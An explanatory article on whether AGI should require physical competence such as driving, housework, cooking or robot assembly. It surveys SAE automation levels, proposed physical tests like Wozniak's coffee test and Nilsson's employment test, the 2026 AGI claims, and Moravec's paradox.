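# Whether control of cars, robots and other machines should count as a test of artificial general intelligence

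## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The term began with a small group of researchers, and its meaning shifted as companies adopted it, as the journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). One disagreement is over whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Some researchers hold that a system is not generally intelligent until it can drive a car, do housework or tend a garden. Others hold that general intelligence is a matter of thinking, so a system that never moves anything can have it.

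### The claims of 2026

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, wrote that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied by pointing to cars and domestic robots. Both could be right about the facts, since a model can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and still be unable to clean a kitchen. They disagree about whether physical tasks like cleaning a kitchen matter in judging whether an AI is "general".

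Bigger claims followed in September. On the 3rd, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Neither Huang's statement nor Brockman's included a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society,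 a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Other remarks by the two men suggest what they meant by AGI, and none of them involves physical work. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Brockman tied the start of the "AGI era" to computer use, a model's ability to work ordinary software through the screen. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved. Fridman's yardstick, as Fortune (2026) described it that month, was an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI in terms of top-tier scores in professional examinations, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

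OpenAI's founding definition is less clear. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, and if they count, a system confined to a computer would have to outperform humans at a great deal of desk work to reach "most". Fox Business, by contrast, describes AGI as human-level *cognitive* ability, a definition that does not require control of machines.

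### Terms

A cognitive task is one that a person or a system can do by thinking and communicating, without moving a body or a machine, such as drafting a contract or filling in a tax return on a screen. Embodiment means having sensors and moving parts through which a system acts on its surroundings. Unlike a chatbot, a robot vacuum cleaner is embodied.

A specialised system, also called narrow AI, is built and trained for one kind of task. A chess program, the usual example, is narrow however well it plays. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. For example, they can adapt one language model for translation, programming and legal research.

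Breadth and skill are separate scales. Musser notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A car that crashes less often than human drivers has shown great skill at driving, but its safety record doesn't show whether the same software could do anything else.

Most arguments about driving rely on a six-level scale from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the system and the person.

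| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing lasting; at most it steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system | Automatic parking while the owner holds down a button on the key |
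| 3 | Drives, under stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Driving in slow motorway traffic |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if something fails | Nothing | A driverless shuttle on a university campus |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could | Nothing | Any trip on public roads, whatever the start and end points |

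The "stated conditions", or operating domain, are the places, roads, weather and hours in which the system is meant to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The meaning of Level 4 depends largely on the operating domain. Airport shuttles and people movers have been Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A robotaxi in city traffic is also Level 4. Anyone who cites "Level 4 driving" as a sign of intelligence therefore needs to say where the driving took place.

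Level 5 looks like a better test, since it measures the system against an ordinary human driver with no restriction of place or weather, though a Level 5 car may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a person would. SAE International states that no complete set of tests can establish a feature's level, so an examiner cannot certify that a car has reached Level 5. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do, and a feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle. A critic who demands Level 5 as proof of AGI must therefore still specify how many roads the car has to handle, in which countries, and with what rate of failure.

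Two further terms describe help from a distance. Remote assistance means a distant person helps a vehicle or robot decide what to do, without steering it continuously. In SAE's example, a driverless car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. Teleoperation means a distant person directly controls the machine's movements, for instance by driving a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its depot over a wireless link. SAE calls this remote driving and avoids the word "teleoperation" because other writers use it inconsistently.

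When a machine receives either form of help, a test of intelligence has to establish who did the thinking. A teleoperated robot that folds laundry demonstrates the operator's intelligence and the robot's mechanical ability. Remote assistance is harder to judge. The car in the example did all the driving, but a person supplied the knowledge that a bag can be large and harmless, which is the kind of everyday understanding the test was meant to detect. The number of requests for help per mile, and what they were about, would be more informative than the fact that the driver's seat was empty.

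### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

People who bring cars and robots into an argument about AGI may be making any of three claims.

- Machine control is *necessary* for AGI. A system that fails the test is not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. A system that passes may or may not be.
- Machine control is *sufficient* for AGI. A system that passes is generally intelligent. A system that fails may or may not be.
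- Machine control is *evidence* of AGI. A pass makes general intelligence more likely and a failure makes it less likely, but neither settles the matter.

LeCun's answer to Wilson makes most sense as a claim of necessity or a strong claim about evidence. It can hardly be a claim of sufficiency, because in an earlier interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he thought it "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense". He has also warned against reading too much into single feats. PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* quotes him on people who expected human-level intelligence soon after seeing a machine win at chess.

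Those on the other side of the dispute more often claim that an ability is sufficient for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes broader abilities possible. Musser points out in response that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that in language models, unlike in people, linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly.

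A robotaxi shows how the claims come apart. Suppose that it carries passengers with no human driver, but only within one city. A critic holds that nothing is AGI until it can drive wherever a person can. An enthusiast holds that taking strangers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel is proof enough. The robotaxi fails the critic's test, which is a test of necessity, and passes the enthusiast's, which is a test of sufficiency. Either verdict could be mistaken:

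- If the software can do nothing except drive, the enthusiast has called a specialised system general. This is a false positive.
- If the software could also run a laboratory or learn a new trade, and the owner keeps the car in one city for commercial reasons, the critic has denied general intelligence to a system that has it. This is a false negative. The case is invented, but SAE International does note that limits on an operating domain may reflect revenue and risk management as well as technology.

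A false positive may lead people to trust a narrow system with work it cannot do. After a false negative, they may keep waiting for a capable robot while a system that controls no machines takes over much of the intellectual work.

A system that drives superbly but can do nothing else would refute the claim that driving is sufficient for general intelligence. The claim that driving is necessary fails if even one plainly general mind cannot drive, and humans seem to provide that counterexample already, since many adults have never driven. A defender of the driving test can answer that most of them could learn, and can restate the requirement as an ability to *learn* to drive in a reasonable time. That is a different test from Level 5, and a company's system could pass either one without passing the other.

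The claim about evidence is the weakest, and a little probability makes it exact. Write P(pass | general) for the chance that a generally intelligent system passes a given test, and P(pass | not general) for the chance that some other system passes it. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is general by

P(pass | general) ÷ P(pass | not general).

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten general systems would pass a driving test and three in ten specialised ones would. A pass then triples the odds that a system is general, and a failure cuts them to a seventh (0.1 ÷ 0.7). If engineers improve specialised driving software until nine in ten of those systems also pass, a pass becomes equally likely from either kind of system, and the result no longer changes the odds. At the extremes, a necessary test has P(pass | general) = 1, so a failure proves that a system is not general, and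 a sufficient test has P(pass | not general) = 0, so a pass proves that it is.

People who design tests of AGI often claim only that passing is evidence of AGI. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI agents in unfamiliar game-like environments, found that Astra could complete nearly all of them. It said this did not prove AGI, because its environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of generality, the AGI Society reports.

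### Whose ability the test measures

A physical test always involves a machine as well as an AI system, and the result depends on both. A robot may drop a cup because its software misjudged the handle or because its gripper is weak. Success can also mislead, since an airport shuttle runs on a track with barriers that keep out hazards a driver in open traffic would have to watch for. SAE International separates the driving system from the rest of the vehicle when it classifies driving automation. It assigns levels to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, so one car can be Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 4 on another.

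Even a purely cognitive test requires a careful definition of the system being tested. In ARC Prize's testing, Astra scored 99.9% with software that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removed that reasoning after every move. The model was the same both times, according to Business Standard. A robot's result may likewise depend on the software that connects the model to the motors. A model that nobody has connected to a motor has not taken a physical test, which is different from failing one.

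An AI system's abilities are also distinct from those of the company that owns it. A firm with one model for driving and another for text has shown engineering skill in two fields, but it has not shown that it has one general system. The same confusion can arise when no cars or robots are involved. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra then formalised and verified it, so finding the proof does not count among Astra's own abilities. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes OpenAI's aim as "one AGI, one system, one unified stack", which is a fair standard for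 any company.

A shared design is not enough to make systems general either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality that researchers use, including a contrast between a system that developers could train for any task and one that can already perform many tasks. Two companies might train the same type of neural network, one on traffic and the other on books. The design would be general in the sense that it could be trained for either job, but each trained system could still be narrow.

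Combined systems are harder to classify. Language models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly, and one of those programs could be a driving system. A model that only starts the driving system and names a destination is like a person who orders a taxi, because something else does the driving. If the model also watches the road and changes the plan when a police officer waves traffic back, it does part of the driving.

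## The physical tests that have been proposed

In the Turing test, a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. The test is easy to fake. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodging their questions, as Marcus recounts in *Am I Human?* (2017). Researchers have proposed many replacements, and some require a machine to do physical work.

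### Making coffee in a stranger's house

The best-known physical test grew out of a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. In a *PC World* interview in July 2007 he predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter a home it did not know and make coffee there, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test for a meeting of AGI researchers at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the protocol:

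1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment and has to ring or knock.
2. It explains itself to the householder and goes in once invited. The householder has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of AI.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

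The robot may ask questions, and in practice it must ask how the householder takes coffee, but nobody may physically help it.

Each step draws on several abilities. The robot needs vision to find its way and recognise objects, and it may have to follow the householder's pointing finger to the right cabinet for the coffee. Pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup probably means correcting the movement as it goes. The robot also has to plan at several levels, from the path of its arm to the order of the steps. Hall thought the combination was the hard part. In a laboratory, researchers define the task and lay out the equipment beforehand, whereas a robot in a strange kitchen may have to discover for itself that the filters have run out.

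Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) argue in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that cheating on the coffee-making test would be extremely difficult. A builder could store a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but not the arm movements for every combination of worktop, tin and scoop. The only economical approach, they say, is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. This assumes that the builder wants to limit spending, but a company seeking publicity might spend heavily on a robot that can only make coffee.

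The protocol sets no time limit and no number of homes. Its nearest thing to a pass mark is a 10-year-old who, after a week of practice in different homes, could make coffee in "the vast majority" of them. That is much harder to demonstrate than a single success, because a robot that can make coffee in only half of all homes will pass a one-home trial half the time. If "the vast majority" means 90%, the robot would need to succeed in 29 randomly chosen homes in a row before an examiner could rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence.

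MIRI quotes a shorter version from 2012 by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues, in which the robot goes into an average American house, identifies the coffee machine, works out what the buttons do and finds the coffee. This version leaves out the doorstep and the householder, so a robot could pass without speaking to anyone.

Hall and the other researchers at the meeting did not claim that every AGI must make coffee. Adams and colleagues call making coffee a Turing test equivalent for *embodied* AGI, and it is one of seven scenarios in their article. In another, the system attends a real high-school class as a figure on a screen and does not have to process video or balance a body. Hall did not think driving was a good test. He gave it as an example of a well-specified skill that ordinary software engineering was close to achieving, given enough talent and money.

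### Cooking in any kitchen

Gary Marcus extended the coffee test in May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In his open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". An article that Marcus wrote with Wadhwa (2022), an entrepreneur who joined his side of the bet, changed the wording to "any old random kitchen".

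Cooking involves much more than making coffee, because a cook handles knives, hot fat and raw meat, gets several dishes ready at the same time, and finds a substitute when an ingredient is missing. Marcus did not specify a menu, a time limit or a standard for "competent", so the two sides would have had to agree on all three before settling the bet.

The other four tasks, which need no body, are following a film, answering questions about a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would win if AI managed any three of the five, and Marcus later added that a single system had to manage all three. An AI could therefore win without cooking, and cooking alone would not be enough, so in the terms of the previous section, Marcus treated cooking as evidence of AGI rather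 than as a necessary or sufficient condition for it.

He told Musk in the letter that a general-purpose domestic robot would need far more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because every home is different and has its own dangers, while engineers build roads much the same way from town to town.

Marcus and Miles Brundage dropped the cook item from a later list of ten tasks, which they drew up for a bet about the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they say they left out physical action, "such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen", because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They kept the tasks involving films, novels, code and proofs. The additions include legal briefs, unfamiliar video games and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

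They left out cooking for practical reasons, which doesn't imply that either man thinks it is irrelevant to intelligence. Still, a system could meet their threshold for strong evidence of generality without moving anything. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited the same ten tasks as criteria in September 2026, when he replied to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, has suggested a looser household test, the Physical Turing Test. Walturn's *The Quiet Revolution* describes it as a test in which someone comes home to a clean house with dinner on the table and cannot tell whether a person or a machine did the work. The householder sees only the result, so an examiner would have to check separately whether a person was controlling the machine remotely.

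### Doing people's jobs

Adams and colleagues point out that making coffee is a special case of a broader test, the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in a later Foresight Institute post. To colleagues who might find this too difficult, Nilsson replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He measured progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

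His examples came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 occupations. The same sample of 22 appears in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). It includes office jobs, such as computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, and jobs like "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner", dishwasher and roofer's helper, but no driving jobs.

The sample gives a rough idea of how many of the jobs a system with no body could do. Eight of the 22 are plainly manual: the cleaner, the dishwasher, the roofer's helper, the farm, greenhouse or nursery worker, the home health aide, the small engine repairer, the machine assembler and the hand packer. Excluding them leaves 14 jobs, or 64%. Four more (security guard, tour guide, library assistant and retail salesperson) usually require someone to be on site, and excluding those too leaves 10, or 45%. Whether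 a system with no body could do "most" of the jobs therefore depends on how these four are classified.

Nilsson later relaxed the condition. MIRI reports that he thought it enough to show that machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not employers automated them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

He also wanted one educable system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each. Measuring the fraction of jobs that machines can do does not test for this, because a thousand separate programs would score as well as one system that had learned a thousand jobs. Adams and colleagues call this danger the "big switch statement", in which developers join narrow programs together and a simple selector picks the right one for each task.

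MIRI suggested making the employment test more exact by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, with a vocational exam for each, and having machines sit the exams. Its example is the US commercial driver's licence, including both the written and driving exams. This is the only one of these job-based tests that explicitly involves controlling a vehicle. MIRI concedes that the full set would be a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should learn much faster than they do.

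Another weakness of exams written for people, according to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, is that they can give misleading results for AI, because they were designed to compare people or to judge whether a person is fit for a task. A driving examiner, for example, sees only a short stretch of driving and assumes the driver has the other abilities needed. Any adult who parks well and obeys the signs can presumably also tell an empty bag from a rock, but a machine's ability to do so has to be checked.

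### Caring for one person for years

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks works out what a robot would need to do to be a good elder care worker. He imagines one that lives with an ageing man named Rodney and helps him stay in his own home. By his standard, it should do the job as well as one could expect of a person in similar circumstances.

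Much of the work is social. The robot has to recognise family, friends, regular tradespeople and delivery drivers, even without a clear view of their faces, and know who should not come in. If someone leaves the room and a person in similar clothes returns a minute later, it should infer that this is the same person. When Rodney's daughter arrives, it may need to tell her quietly that he is cranky today because of his medicine, which means keeping track of what she already knows and what she ought to know. It also has to notice that the grandchild it met as a baby is now a college graduate.

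The robot's physical work grows as Rodney declines. At first it tidies up, treating a used tissue on the floor differently from a sock. It fetches things from high shelves, and later it cooks and judges what he ought to eat. Eventually it helps him in the bathroom and in and out of bed. Brooks notes that people who can no longer get in and out of bed alone often have to leave home, so help with this twice a day might delay the move for years. But lifting a frail, unsteady and possibly confused person requires split-second decisions about which movements are safe and will not frighten them.

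The two kinds of work often overlap. As Rodney starts to lose words, the robot has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there", whatever the lighting in the room. It must judge when urging him to do something for himself is good for him and when it is unkind. One morning it notices that his pyjamas are wet, and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks would expect a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision afterwards.

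Brooks paired this robot with a services logistics planner, a second system that has no body. Its example task is to design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one before, so it has no past wards to train on. The planner has to account for things its instructions leave out, such as corridors wide enough for new equipment, bored relatives in the waiting room, and patients who miss life-saving appointments because of traffic. It also has to defend its choices to the hospital and to insurers.

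Brooks has spent his career on robots, but he did not make a body a condition of AGI. He wrote that being effective as either the care worker or the planner would be a much more solid test than Turing's, and that he could have picked other occupations. But he insisted that the planner understand what human life is like. Whether a system can gain that understanding without a body is a separate dispute.

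Neither job comes with a score. Brooks compares them to a PhD, which nobody earns through a single multiple-choice test, and says people would have to keep challenging and evaluating the systems over many years. This is realistic but slow. Rodney might live with the robot for ten or twenty years, and its makers would surely replace the software many times before the evaluation ended.

### Building from instructions

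Construction tasks are much quicker to judge. In January 2015 Marcus and two colleagues gathered some 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, to plan a set of contests to replace the Turing test. Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* describes one of them, which Marcus called the "Ikea test". A robot would have to look at the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture, interpret the instructions and put it together. Entrants might begin in simulation, but Marcus said the ultimate winner would need "an actual robot, actual objects". The organisers had not yet written the rules, and Marcus thought the pass mark could be set at the level of a child, an average person or an expert.

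Charles Ortiz of the speech-recognition company Nuance proposed a fuller version, described in the same *Am I Human?* article. His test has two tracks. On the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts, with spoken, written and illustrated instructions. On the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and a series of increasingly open requests: build a wall, build a house, attach a garage to the house. At the end of each track, it has to explain what it did. Ortiz considered the test essentially impossible to game but admitted it would be cumbersome to run. Virtual reality would make it easier to automate but would leave out physical complications such as a slipping part or a breeze.

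Whether a robot has passed the flat-pack test depends on how much of the assembly it must work out for itself. Bach (2018) reports in *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task* that a robot in Singapore assembled an Ikea chair in about 20 minutes that year, but researchers had first given it instructions on how the pieces fit together, so it did not have to interpret the leaflet. *Flat-Pack Bench* tests understanding of assembly without a robot. It tested whether vision-language models can follow furniture parts through space and time during assembly, and found significant limitations in the models tested.

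A construction task also appears in a well-known forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The prediction market Manifold has a question with the same title that sets out the same four criteria. One is that the system can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from human-readable instructions. A single demonstration is enough. The other three are a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, a wide-ranging knowledge test and a set of programming problems.

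The Metaculus question assumes that the system has suitable moving parts, so weak grippers should not count against the software. It also requires one unified system, not a bundle of separate programs, so the system must be able, for example, to report its progress and name the parts as it builds. The question can also resolve without anyone seeing a car built, through either a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

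### Tending a garden

Gardening comes up in arguments about AGI, but none of the proposals above includes a gardening test with its own pass condition. The closest is the job "Farm, Greenhouse, Nursery Worker" on Nilsson's list, where the only standard is doing the job acceptably.

A gardening test would have some advantages over the coffee test. Adams and colleagues list features that a good environment for testing AGI should have, including patterns that play out over several time scales and a system that has to keep operating for a long time. Making coffee takes minutes. In a garden, a seedling may wilt within a day, while the effects of bad pruning may not show until the following year. No two plants are alike, and the gardener has to tell weeds from seedlings the owner wants.

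The slow results would also make the test hard to score. If the tomatoes fail in August, the cause could be overwatering in June, poor soil or a cold week that no gardener could have prevented. A fair version would give the robot and a human novice the same advice and similar plots in many gardens, then compare the results at the end of the growing season. The testers would have to decide whether to measure success by the plants' survival, the size of the harvest or the owner's satisfaction, since a garden can do well on one measure and badly on another.

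### The tests compared

| Test | Novelty of setting | Length of task | Social demands | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test (2009 protocol) | A home the robot has never seen | Minutes; no limit set | Introduces itself, asks questions, follows gestures | Serves suitable coffee without physical help; number of homes not set |
| Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Any kitchen | Not stated | None stated | "Competent"; one of five tasks, of which AI must do three |
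| Physical Turing Test | An ordinary home | Hours | Little; the householder is out | Householder cannot tell who did the work |
| Employment test | Ordinary workplaces | Whole jobs | From slight (dishwasher) to heavy (family counsellor) | Fraction of jobs done acceptably |
| Vocational exams | Exam conditions | Depends on the exam | Depends on the job | Results across a standard list of exams |
| Elder care worker | One home, which changes over time | Ten to twenty years | Very heavy | No single measure; years of evaluation |
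| Flat-pack and construction tests | New parts or open-ended requests | Not stated | In Ortiz's version, explains its work | Correct assembly; pass mark not settled |
| Metaculus model kit | A named kit or an equivalent | Not stated | Can report progress and name parts | One demonstration, a developer's statement or a vote |

Tests that are easier to score tend to have more familiar settings. The Metaculus clause names a particular kit, which makes a result easy to recognise but also lets a developer practise on that kit until the robot gets it right. Brooks's robot faces new situations for as long as Rodney lives, and no examiner could reduce its record to a number. Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen related tasks in an environment that the builders do not know in advance, and acknowledged that this is far less well specified than a chess match.

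When claims of AGI multiplied in September 2026, the AGI Society reviewed GPT-6 Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed, including Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. The scores it highlighted were all for work on a computer, such as 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of operating ordinary software. It added that other proposed dimensions of general intelligence "have not been directly evaluated on GPT-6 Astra". For robots and self-driving cars, it cited separate research, including comparisons of crash rates between human drivers and Waymo's robotaxis, but this research measures other systems and so cannot substitute for a physical test of Astra.

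## The case for requiring physical competence

In his July 2026 reply to Wilson, LeCun objected that there were no Level 5 self-driving cars and no robots that could match a ten-year-old, or even a cat. These are different standards. Driving is a paid job that a teenager can learn with some hours of practice. A ten-year-old has no job but can clear the table in an unfamiliar house. A cat does no human work, so comparing robots with cats makes sense only if people share part of their intelligence with other animals.

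Many robotics researchers hold similar views. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, report wide agreement that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. If embodiment is part of the definition, a system that cannot control a body is not AGI. If it is only a path, a system could learn from a body during training and then do all its work in a data centre. Wang and Sun define "embodied AGI" as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, which allows for an AGI with no body.

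### Scope: how much human work is physical

One argument is that an intelligence without physical competence is not general. A 2022 essay, which called embodiment indispensable for AGI, required a system to be at least as good as a human in every respect. The essayist imagined an AI that exists only on the internet, where it automates software jobs, runs a laboratory and writes magnificent prose, but is of little use to factories, building sites, farms and mines. The essayist compared this AI to a program that plays only chess and Go. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), writing that computers might soon meet most needs for information and leave people with an even larger number of essential physical tasks, such as construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

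That number depends on what one counts. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* divides US working hours into physical and nonphysical. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) counts the jobs that a person could do entirely from home. Neither measure includes unpaid work. In 2025 Americans averaged 3.32 hours a day on paid work and 1.99 on household activities, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

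| What one counts in the United States | Share that needs no physical work, or no presence outside the home |
|---|---|
| Paid working hours (McKinsey Global Institute) | About 65% |
| Jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% |
| Wages (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% |
| Paid and household hours together | About 44% |

The last row is a rough calculation that applies McKinsey's split to the paid hours and treats all household activities as physical except household management. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities* lists household management at 0.17 hours a day and cooking and washing up at 0.71 hours, more than cleaning, laundry and gardening combined.

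A system confined to a computer could therefore meet OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" if work is measured by paid hours, but not if it is measured by jobs or wages. Counting jobs overstates the need for physical skill, because some people work in person without doing anything very dexterous. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives pharmacists as an example. Counting hours understates it, because a few minutes of lifting can keep a whole job out of a computer's reach. The shares also vary by country. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey can be done at home, against more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom, so the same system would seem more general if judged against Swedish jobs than Turkish ones.

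An obvious objection is that a system with no arms will fail at bricklaying however intelligent it is. The 2022 essayist conceded that "bodily tasks need a body" is a tautology, then considered the best case for the other side, a hypothetical model that had learned only from images and text but could operate any robot at the first attempt at least as well as a person steering it remotely. The essayist doubted that this would work without data from machines with similar sensors and joints. But such a model would have physical competence without a body of its own, and it should qualify under a fair version of the scope argument.

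The scope argument supports requiring physical competence only if AGI is defined by the work that humans do. Someone who defines AGI as cognitive ability can reject the requirement without getting any fact wrong. The argument also favours a broad sample of jobs, like Nilsson's, over requiring Level 5 driving, because a system that could farm, nurse and lay bricks would cover a great deal of physical work even if it had never driven a car.

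### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Computers of the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks, but computers connected to cameras and arms took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and were unreliable at it. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with stereo vision, took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course.

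Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that were good at recognising things and finding their way ate better, escaped more predators and protected more of their young, so natural selection kept improving those abilities. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and arithmetic did nothing for our early ancestors' survival. People see and walk without effort because they inherit neural circuitry highly suited to those tasks, but they find long division hard because they have to use the same circuitry for it. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that a person uses hundreds of billions of neurons to do a calculation in minutes that a few hundred, rewired for the purpose, could do in milliseconds.

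Moravec believed that most human intelligence lies below conscious awareness. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", in a passage quoted in Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), and thought that it works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. In an exchange with Hanson (1998), he said that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only its conscious surface. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec 2000) compares calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are easier to make well in a shallow pan. Someone who accepts this picture can agree that an AI's mathematical proofs are correct and still think that the system lacks most of what makes up human intelligence.

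LeCun's cat cannot add, but it has the older abilities, and a robot that cannot match it seems to lack something basic. But Moravec did not think housework needed anything like a human mind. He expected robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010, and he thought the brainpower of a guppy would be enough to guide a machine through unfamiliar buildings. He was too optimistic about the date. If he was right about the brainpower needed, though, keeping house would not show that a robot has human-level intelligence, even though failing at it would show that the robot lacks something important.

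He blamed the gap on weak computers and estimated how weak they were:

1. The retina watches about a million small regions and makes about 10 detections of an edge or a movement per second in each, or 10 million detections per second.
2. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. Matching it would take about 75 trillion instructions per second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.

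Moravec added that if robots still lacked some animal skill once computers had this much power, scientists would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. He saw no evidence of one in 1999. That much power is now available. Erdil puts the brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. Robots can't always use it, because they have to react quickly. Wang and Sun mention two robot models that their developers kept below 5 billion parameters, which is small for a modern AI model. Even so, computing power no longer looks like the main obstacle. Erdil thinks the brain has better algorithms for skills that evolved long ago and are valuable for survival, and that machines can make up for this where they have far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime.

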